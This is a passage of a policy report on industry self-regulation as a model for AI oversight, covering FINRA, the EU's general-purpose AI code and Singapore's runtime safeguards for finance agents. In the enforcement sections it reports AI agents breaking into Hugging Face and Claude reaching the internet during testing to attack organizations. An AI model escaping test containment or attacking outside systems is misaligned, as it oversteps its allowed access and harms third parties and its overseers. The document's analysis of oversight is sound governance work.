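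One explanation is that an auditor can only check what a standard requires. If the standard requires a plan for reducing waste, the auditor confirms that the company has one, whether or not its emissions fall. Certification also had less to add by 2002, because the law had come to require most of what the program did. Quality Digest reports that 87% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002.

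The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members of the program have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that outsiders audit nearly 1,200 of their facilities. These figures do not show that membership caused the reduction, because they include no comparison with similar companies outside the program.

### When firms keep their promises

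Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

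The finding about threats complicates the case for a legal backstop. A company that signs only to avoid punishment may do the minimum, while regular inspection gives every signatory a reason to keep complying. CAST fits this pattern fairly well, because airlines joined voluntarily but FAA inspectors still inspected them. The finding about poor records is a more serious problem for voluntary standards, because the least careful firms determine the minimum level of safety.

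Across the three industries, results were generally better where the regulator was more involved, but this does not prove that the regulator made the difference. Airlines had more to gain from safety than chemical companies had from cutting emissions, and it is easier to count cars with automatic brakes than to judge a waste-reduction plan. The fall in chemical accidents shows that a program without a regulator can work when its members suffer much of the harm from failure.

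The nuclear power industry is a closer comparison to Responsible Care because an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, also ran its safety program. According to research cited by King and Lenox, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It inspected its members' plants and had the backing of a powerful regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member. Each time, the commission then made its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

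## FINRA and the AI companies' planned standards body

Like the nuclear industry's institute, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that inspects its own members and is backed by a public regulator. FINRA can also fine a member or put it out of business, which the institute cannot do. It was formed in 2007, when a national brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and over 600,000 brokers, and it helped write the price bands for share trading.

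### FINRA's powers

US law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA. Members fund it through fees and elect part of its board of governors. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Small firms, defined as those with 150 brokers or fewer, elect three of the industry governors.

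FINRA drafts its own rules, but most changes take effect only after the SEC has published them for comment and approved them. FINRA's examiners visit each firm at least once every four years and the riskiest firms every year. If they find a serious violation, FINRA can bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. An expelled firm cannot legally continue as a broker for the public. A firm can appeal the panel's decision within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

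These powers do not cover firms that give investment advice but do not act as brokers. Such firms register with the SEC or a state instead, and do not have to join FINRA.

### Misconduct among financial advisers

The best evidence on FINRA's record is *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru. They used FINRA's public disclosure records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015, and counted events such as settled customer complaints, regulatory penalties and dismissals after allegations of wrongdoing.

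About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Roughly a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. If six in every 1,000 advisers offend in an average year, about 30 in every 1,000 with a record do.

About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of that half found another job in the industry within a year. They tended to join firms whose staff also had worse records. Some of careful firms' worst advisers thus moved to careless ones. An industry can therefore have many strict firms and still have a low minimum standard.

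The study cannot show whether misconduct would have been more common without FINRA, because there was no similar group of brokers outside its system. A settlement does not prove guilt, and the records omit any misconduct that customers never noticed. The repeat offending is harder to excuse, since FINRA held the data that predicted it. But outsiders could measure the problem only because FINRA publishes the records.

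Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, collects other criticisms. Senator Elizabeth Warren has said that FINRA favors the firms that pay its bills over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm saves $10 million a year by neglecting its controls, and has a 20% chance each year of a $20 million fine. The expected fine is

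0.20 × $20 million = $4 million,

so the firm gains $6 million a year on average. The threat of expulsion could change that, but only if the firm believes FINRA would expel a large member.

FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". It labeled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it may benefit from a harsh view of brokers, but it based its list on public records of complaints and penalties.

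### Small brokers and a constitutional challenge

Every FINRA member, however small, needs written supervisory procedures, qualified supervisors and an annual certification by its chief executive. The number of member firms fell from about 5,000 in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023.

That decline fits the theory that compliance costs drive out small firms, but the evidence is weak because the financial crisis also closed some brokers, commissions fell, and many advisers moved to firms that only give advice. Some of those advisers may have moved to escape FINRA's rules, and nobody has convincingly separated these causes.

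Alpine Securities, a small Utah broker, has also challenged FINRA's right to punish its members, after FINRA tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure. Alpine argued that the Constitution does not let a private body exercise government power without adequate government control. In November 2024 a federal appeals court partly agreed. It ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC could review the decision, because the firm would probably be out of business by the time a later review ended. The court let FINRA continue the case and did not decide Alpine's other claims. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

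The ruling implies that a private body modeled on FINRA can shut companies down only if a public authority oversees it and can intervene before a shutdown takes effect.

### The July proposals for AI

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body for "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. He based the proposal on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

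The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain levels on them would count as frontier. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. For AI agents, they would also look for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States, wherever their developers were based, while other models would be exempt.

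Hassabis's wording, "up to 30 days", would let a company submit a model only two days before release. He also set no date or criterion for moving from voluntary to compulsory review. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, accepted the practical case for starting with volunteers but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

The planned standards body won support from Microsoft's Satya Nadella and polite responses from Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something stronger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his alternative to the Federal Aviation Administration, with a government agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release.

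The Trump administration was already working on a similar plan. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent body that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. AI companies had complained about unpredictable interventions. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to one of its own at the government's request. A standing body with published tests would give the companies more certainty.

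It was unclear who would pay for this body, what it would test or what the SEC would do. The SEC has long supervised private regulators, but FINRA's power over brokers comes from securities laws that Congress passed. An executive order probably could not give an AI body the same power over developers.

### The companies go ahead without the government

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia opposed the public-private plan. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible", The Straits Times reported. Both had commercial reasons for their views, since Meta competes with the companies behind the plan and Nvidia sells more chips when AI development is fast, but they could still be right about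 the plan's risks to competition.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李, gives the fullest account of what happened next, summarizing reporting by The Information. The administration's draft order stalled after the two men publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. On September 24, The Information reported that the three companies planned to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

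The authority would have four main tasks:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spell out how laboratories should carry out safety promises they have already made
- set qualifications for independent auditors

The second task, incident reporting, would have been useful immediately, because a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code, during a safety test. But reporting is already partly a legal duty for the largest developers. Since January 2026, California has required them to report serious incidents within 15 days.

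The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or how to divide that work with the government's own testing center. Some members thought the center lacked the resources to do enough testing. The group had not settled the rules for membership either. It did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

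It will be hard for the standards body to be independent, because people with enough experience to run or advise it are likely to have ties to the companies or to the officials who deal with them. Paul Christiano, a candidate for scientific adviser, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the government's testing center. For chief executive, the companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who was a White House AI adviser until June 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

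### How the plan compares with FINRA

| Power | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers that deal with the public | Voluntary review at first, later compulsory for frontier models sold in the US | Undecided, with no legal duty to join |
| Public approval of rules | SEC approves most changes | Federal oversight, with details left open | None |
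| Inspection | FINRA's own examiners | The body's own tests, partly with federal agencies | Qualified outside auditors, with the body's own testing undecided |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no US release for a model that fails | Not set out |

The September plan has none of the powers that make FINRA a regulator. It is more like the early Responsible Care program, although its emphasis on outside auditors is an improvement on that program's practice of having each chief executive sign a form.

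The most important difference is that FINRA membership is compulsory. A broker that dislikes a FINRA rule has to obey it or leave the business, whereas an AI developer that dislikes a standard could refuse to join the standards body, or leave it, and still sell its models. Large customers could discourage this by buying only from members, much as fund managers made brokers adopt FIX. But they would do this for safety standards only if they expected to suffer the harm from unsafe models themselves.

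FINRA's examiners can demand a member's records, whereas outside testers of AI models work under confidentiality agreements, one release at a time, with whatever access the company allows, according to a Council on Foreign Relations analysis. Members of the planned AI body could agree by contract to give better access, and even to face penalties, but stricter terms would give a company more reason to leave.

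Government approval of the rules also affects the companies' legal risk. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC supervised them. A standards body with no government supervisor could not use that defense. But supervision can also leave an anticompetitive practice in place for a long time. Brokers had charged customers the same minimum rates for well over a century, and the SEC had supervised the practice for four decades before abolishing it in 1975.

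### Open-weight and smaller developers

Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

Hassabis's exemption addresses part of this complaint, because a start-up whose model falls below the threshold would have nothing to submit. But whoever sets the threshold decides which competitors face the tests, and capabilities spread quickly. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80 when the best models score 85. A year later, the best models score 95 and a small company's open-weight model scores 82. If the threshold stays at 80, the small company has to go through the same review as Google. If the body raises it to 90, the small company is exempt, although its model can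 do most of what worried people a year earlier. Hassabis wants the thresholds to keep pace with AI's progress, which suggests the body would raise them, and that would help competition more than safety.

Open-weight developers could also find it impossible to meet a standard written for company-run services. Hassabis expects companies to help fix critical weaknesses found after release. Google can change a model that runs on its own computers, but an open-weight developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The risk is also greater for open-weight models, so a stricter test before release may be justified. Representatives of open-source developers could help judge how strict the standard should be, and Hassabis would give them seats on the board. The reports on the September plan mention no such seats.

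The companies' case rests mainly on speed and expertise. Hassabis expects to update the tests about every three months at first, which would be difficult for an agency that has to consult on each change. Industry can also pay for scarce specialists and large amounts of computing. An agreed standard could later help legislators, as the work of the Federal Reserve's LIBOR committee did. But regulators put much more pressure on that committee than they have so far put on the AI companies.

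### Two designs for an independent body

According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, two of whose authors previously worked on AI at the National Security Agency and NIST, a FINRA-style body could work if its designers settle some questions first. Its tests would produce secrets that foreign spies want, and allies may not accept an American body funded by American companies. The science of testing is also immature, and a certificate can go out of date as soon as a model changes.

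They mainly advise separating three jobs: defining what counts as safe, building shared testing tools, and running the evaluations. They say AI companies could pay for the tools but should contribute nothing to defining safety. They compare companies that pay their own evaluators with the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 crisis.

This separation is stricter than FINRA's, since brokers' fees pay for both its rule-writing and its examinations. It would address the conflict that arose when banks supplied both the data behind Basel II and the estimates that went into it. But someone else would have to fund the standards, and a small grant could leave the people writing them dependent on the laboratories for technical knowledge.

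Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, worries more about political control. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis (2026) writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve since a Supreme Court decision in June, and would also control an AI regulator. This worry gained some support in November, when PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the government's testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

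Gadinis proposes that an independent board write the standard and outside auditors check compliance, as in accounting. The accounting profession founded an international standards committee in 1973, which Gadinis describes as a club for its first quarter century. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a board replaced the committee. Its full-time members had to give up their ties to firms and received their pay from a separate foundation. Securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments, but not over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

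The example supports independence, but it also shows the value of legal backing. The club reformed because a regulator had something it wanted, and its standards became the minimum because governments made them compulsory. Accounting also shows the weakness of letting clients choose and pay their auditors. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a public body to inspect audit firms.

### Auditors by December 31

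On September 29, five days after the report on the companies' plan, Trump signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Nvidia. The signatories include the two companies whose leaders had opposed a standards body. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

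At a meeting on December 3, the companies and the administration's task force set the first deadlines. Each company must form an internal team to monitor its models' safety and hire an outside auditor by December 31. There is no penalty for missing the date, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, oversaw FINRA when he chaired the SEC.

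The companies must hire auditors before they have settled what the auditors will check. Their deadlines for setting control standards are not until January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The Standards Authority was meant to set the auditors' qualifications, but the companies may not launch it until 2027. Responsible Care's auditors made no detectable difference to emissions or accidents, even though they had a finished standard to work from.

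### Amodei's call for legislation

In November one of the companies behind the Standards Authority asked for binding law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the laboratories, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. Amodei rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

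Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily. It works with embedded evaluators and has a 14-day version of the speed limit, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei argues that such examples spread because employees and customers prefer responsible companies, and says that competitors have copied Anthropic's practices after losing recruits to it. This may work on rivals who compete for the same people, but it gives a developer that competes only on price little reason to change. Amodei concedes that companies face commercial pressure to cut corners.

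Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But by December 4 Congress had three substantial bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent organizations to check models, so a private body could still have a role under either.

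The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Most of its requirements would take effect 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

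## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice is backed by law, whereas the American companies' planned standards body would not be. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Every developer must document its models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

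The Act states these duties in general terms, and the code describes one detailed way to meet them. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign and follow the code will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance another way. *Regulating AI Agents* describes this benefit as a presumption of conformity, but the preamble to the drafts stated that following the code was not conclusive evidence of compliance.

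The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. For models already on the market, the rules become enforceable only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### Who wrote the code

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, convened the drafting in 2024. It chose 13 experts with no financial interest in the industry, including Yoshua Bengio, to write the text. More than 1,000 companies, academics, campaign groups and others contributed, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

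The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. An opening consultation received 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts received 354 and 336. The final version appeared on July 10, 2025, about two months after the date set in the Act.

Model developers also met the experts in separate workshops. They could comment but not vote, much as British banks advised the trustee who decided on the open banking standard. They had a reason to cooperate, because the Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

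### How the safety chapter works

The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the final text. Each developer writes a framework for managing four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability and the safeguards each tier requires. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it, decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends the AI Office a report justifying the decision.

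Suppose a developer's second tier for cyberattacks begins when a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 45%. The code requires a safety margin for errors in testing. With a margin of ten percentage points, the developer has to treat the model as second-tier and add the safeguards for that tier. But the developer chooses both the threshold and the margin, so a competitor that used the same margin and set its threshold at 70% could release a model with the same score without those safeguards.

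Developers set their own thresholds under the code, much as banks supplied their own estimates of borrower default under Basel II. The AI Office can question these thresholds, but it has no common formula for comparing them across developers.

### What changed between the drafts

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) included key performance indicators to track whether each safeguard was in place and working. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced them with sharper reporting requirements. This probably weakened the code more than any other change. Without common indicators, the chapter mainly prescribes procedures, as Responsible Care did, although AI developers have to justify their results to a regulator that can fine them.

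Whistleblower protection also became weaker. The second draft had a separate commitment on it, but the final text lists a promise not to retaliate against staff who report risks to the authorities as only one of seven examples of a "healthy risk culture". The chapter's expert drafters acknowledged that existing legal protection had gaps and asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel, which it has since done.

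Outside testing moved in the other direction. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, said that the third draft had "considerably diluted" the safeguards overall but had made it harder for developers to avoid independent assessment. Industry bodies called the external assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The requirement stayed in the final text, with two exceptions:

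- The model is no more capable or risky than one that already counts as safe.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint any.

The first exception should rarely help a developer releasing its most capable model yet. The second is a larger gap, because a developer that finds no evaluator only has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. However, under the final text, developers may not retaliate against evaluators who study a model after its release and follow certain rules. Developers also normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

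The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Developers must publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CAIDP, a campaign group that took part in the drafting, had complained that the third draft undermined transparency.

The chapter also applies only to models, not to the products that companies build with them. It lists several dangers that matter for AI agents, including collusion between AI systems, and requires developers to consider how others are likely to use their models. But a start-up that builds a shopping agent on another company's model has no duties under the chapter.

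### Access and overreach

After the final version appeared, several members of the European Parliament, including Axel Voss, wrote that most developers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes. CCIA Europe, a trade association for large technology companies, objected that the code was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported both complaints.

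The experts disclosed their workshops with developers in the drafts' opening statements, along with meetings with Parliament and member states. This addresses the charge of secrecy but not the complaint about the final draft, since a company that sees a text early has more time to argue for changes. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the official position on overreach is that the code is guidance on existing duties and creates no new ones.

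The changes between drafts suggest that developers had some influence but did not control the result. They avoided the performance indicators, but not the external testing that their trade bodies disliked. Kevin Young found a similar pattern in banks' lobbying of the Basel Committee.

### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing, as CCIA did, that the code went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either.

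The number of signatures is weak evidence about safety, because the experts expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only 5 to 15 developers. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model that the safety chapter covers. Meta's refusal to sign also matters less than it would for a purely voluntary standard, because Meta still has to comply with the Act.

The code lets small developers send less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. The threshold of 10^25 operations poses a greater risk to them because, if it is left unchanged, a small company could face duties designed for the leading laboratories even though its model was well behind theirs. The experts warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise it or add other criteria.

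### What developers changed

The leading developers already had safety frameworks before the final code appeared. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risks, lists the versions in use that autumn:

| Developer | Date of framework | Position on the safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 15, 2025 | Signed |
| Anthropic | May 14, 2025 | Signed |
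| Meta | July 14, 2025 | Refused |
| xAI | August 20, 2025 | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | September 22, 2025 | Signed, through Google |

OpenAI and Anthropic were still using frameworks that predated the final code. Meta updated its framework four days after the code appeared, and then refused to sign the code. The drafts may have influenced all of these frameworks, but the dates are not clear evidence that they did. The Ada Lovelace Institute said in its comments on the third draft that the code largely drew on companies' existing practices. That would also explain why most of the leading developers were willing to sign.

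The same comparison covers three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, but lists no framework for any of them. If the code were raising the minimum level of safety, the change should be easiest to see at companies like these.

The clearest change is that signatories must now give a regulator information they could previously keep to themselves. They must send the AI Office their unredacted frameworks, a report on each new model, and an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The full reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are more thorough than the reports developers published before.

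New developers can also start from a free template based on the code. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the code's safety chapter.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the people who wrote the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

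The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected developers to have signed the code or to be complying with its chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm represents developers before the AI Office, and he describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

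The code's first serious test involves two signatories. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Under the code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. In August, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported a complaint by Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who steered the Act through Parliament, that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. If he is right, the reporting deadline did not give the EU early warning, although OpenAI may have published within the five days or believed the rule did not apply.

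According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, the Commission asked for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. As of December 6, the Commission said it was still assessing the replies.

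The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, but several lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research. The code does cover the period before release. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's development, and the listed security measures include isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves to outside systems. But if the code creates no new duties, the Commission can punish a broken promise only where the Act also applies, so it may be unable to enforce the isolation measure during testing, when it failed.

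In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several campaign groups point to a broader weakness, which is that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. Knight Capital's certification before its trading disaster shows why such checks matter.

### The late standards for high-risk systems

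For "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act leaves the technical details to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. In 2023 the Commission asked the two bodies for standards by April 2025, but their joint committee missed the deadline. Companies were due to start complying in August 2026, and the lack of standards became one of the main arguments for a delay. The EU has since postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

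The code took about nine months. The 13 people who wrote it had an easier job than the standards committee, since they were writing for a handful of developers and could leave many choices to them. They could also settle disputes among themselves, while the committee needs broad agreement among national delegations. The committee also has to cover many industries in enough detail for a company to prove compliance, because following an official EU standard, unlike following the code, creates a presumption of conformity.

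The two deadlines also depended on drafting to different degrees. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule, three weeks after the code appeared, and a late code would not automatically have delayed them. Slow drafting of the standards for high-risk systems helped give companies at least another year before those rules applied. The delay may not have been deliberate, but a company that disliked the rules had little reason to hurry the committee.

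Like the standards, national preparations for enforcement ran late. Yicai reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would be the contact point for enforcement.

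## Singapore's safeguards for AI agents in finance

On July 3, 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published "Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime" (SAFR) with eight companies. SAFR is a reference architecture, meaning a model design for firms to adapt that shows which components a system should have and how they connect. Its main feature is a checkpoint that examines each action an AI agent proposes, such as a payment, before the action takes effect. MAS started with this technical design and has not required anyone to use it, whereas the EU passed its AI rules first and then struggled to get technical standards written in time.

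### From a handbook to a checkpoint

In mid-2023 MAS launched Project MindForge to help financial firms manage the risks of the AI they use, according to a MAS release carried by Mondo Visione. A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms wrote the project's AI risk management toolkit, which MAS published on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. The toolkit contains a handbook and case studies from the participating firms. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) notes that the toolkit covers AI agents as well as older kinds of AI.

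A bank can follow a handbook and set limits for an AI agent, but the agent may still exceed them. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a commentary on SAFR, says MindForge left open the question of how to enforce such limits. MAS took up that question in BuildFin.ai, a newer program in which financial firms, technology companies and research institutes develop AI tools together.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) is the fullest public account of the 22-page SAFR paper from outside MAS. Treblle sells software that monitors the connections between computer systems, so it benefits if banks think SAFR requires such monitoring. Boksic reports that SAFR identified three weaknesses in banks' existing controls. First, banks test a model before they install it and audit its work afterward, but nobody checks an action when the agent attempts it. Second, if an agent asks for human help, staff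 may get only an email or an on-screen warning, with no deadline and no record of their answer. Third, each bank has built its own controls, which do not work with anyone else's.

Knight Capital also had the second weakness, because nobody there acted on its automatic error emails. SAFR addresses this weakness by automating most of the checking. *Financial Services*, a sales page from the software company Akka, quotes the paper's reasoning that the speed and volume of agents' decisions make human review of each one "operationally impossible".

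### How the checkpoint works

Before it acts, the agent fills in a structured record called a governance envelope. The envelope states what the agent wants to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. It also lists the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it made. Four components then process the envelope, as Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains:

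1. **Agent identity.** The system compares the agent with a register of known agents before it looks at anything else.
2. **Controls repository.** This is the firm's rulebook. It combines the firm's own policies, legal requirements, product rules and the customer's instructions.
3. **Disposition engine.** The engine compares the proposed action with the rules and chooses what happens next.
4. **Audit log.** The log keeps a permanent record of every decision.

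The engine either denies an action, escalates it to a human, executes it automatically, or "observes" it, letting it go ahead with a flag for later review. A firm calibrates the engine using five factors: whether the action is reversible, how much money is at stake, how badly a mistake would hurt customers, how sensitive the matter is for regulators, and how unusual the action looks. A bank might therefore let an agent draft a hundred letters on its own but require human approval before it sends one large payment abroad.

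Some of the rules can be checked exactly, such as whether a payment exceeds a spending limit. Others, such as whether the evidence supports the action, require a judgment that software can get wrong. Boksic notes that many of the controls specific to AI are of this second, probabilistic kind.

The log records the envelope, the agent's mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reason for it, and how long each step took. It must also be tamper-evident, meaning that any change to an entry leaves a trace. A common method is to give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later changes a payment of S$40,000 to S$4,000, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the ones after it.

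A firm can build such a checkpoint into each agent or put it in a gateway between all its agents and the payment system. Built-in checks are quick to add to a single agent, but an attacker who takes over the agent may be able to switch them off. A gateway applies the same rules to every agent and keeps working if one of them misbehaves, provided the agents have no other route to the money. However, a fault in the gateway can stop every agent at once. For payments, the gateway is generally safer. It resembles the checks that American brokers must run on orders before they reach an exchange.

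Either way, the firm has to build or buy the system itself, because MAS does not run a central one.

### A payment of S$40,000

Suppose a company lets its treasury agent pay approved suppliers up to S$25,000 without human sign-off. An invoice for S$40,000 arrives, and the agent proposes to pay it.

1. The agent submits an envelope with the amount, the supplier's name and account number, and a copy of the invoice. It adds that it has matched the invoice to a purchase order.
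2. The checkpoint confirms that the company has registered this agent.
3. It retrieves the rules for supplier payments, including the limit of S$25,000 and the list of approved suppliers.
4. The engine finds that the supplier is on the list but that the payment is S$15,000 over the limit, so it escalates.
5. The company's treasurer sees the whole envelope, compares the invoice with the order, and approves or refuses the payment.
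6. The log records the proposal, the rule that stopped it and the treasurer's decision.

The company could set its other rules to produce results like these:

| Proposed payment | Outcome |
|---|---|
| S$18,000 to a supplier that the company pays every month | Execute automatically |
| S$18,000 to an approved supplier, three times the usual amount | Observe |
| S$40,000 to an approved supplier | Escalate |
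| S$40,000 to someone who is not on the list | Deny |

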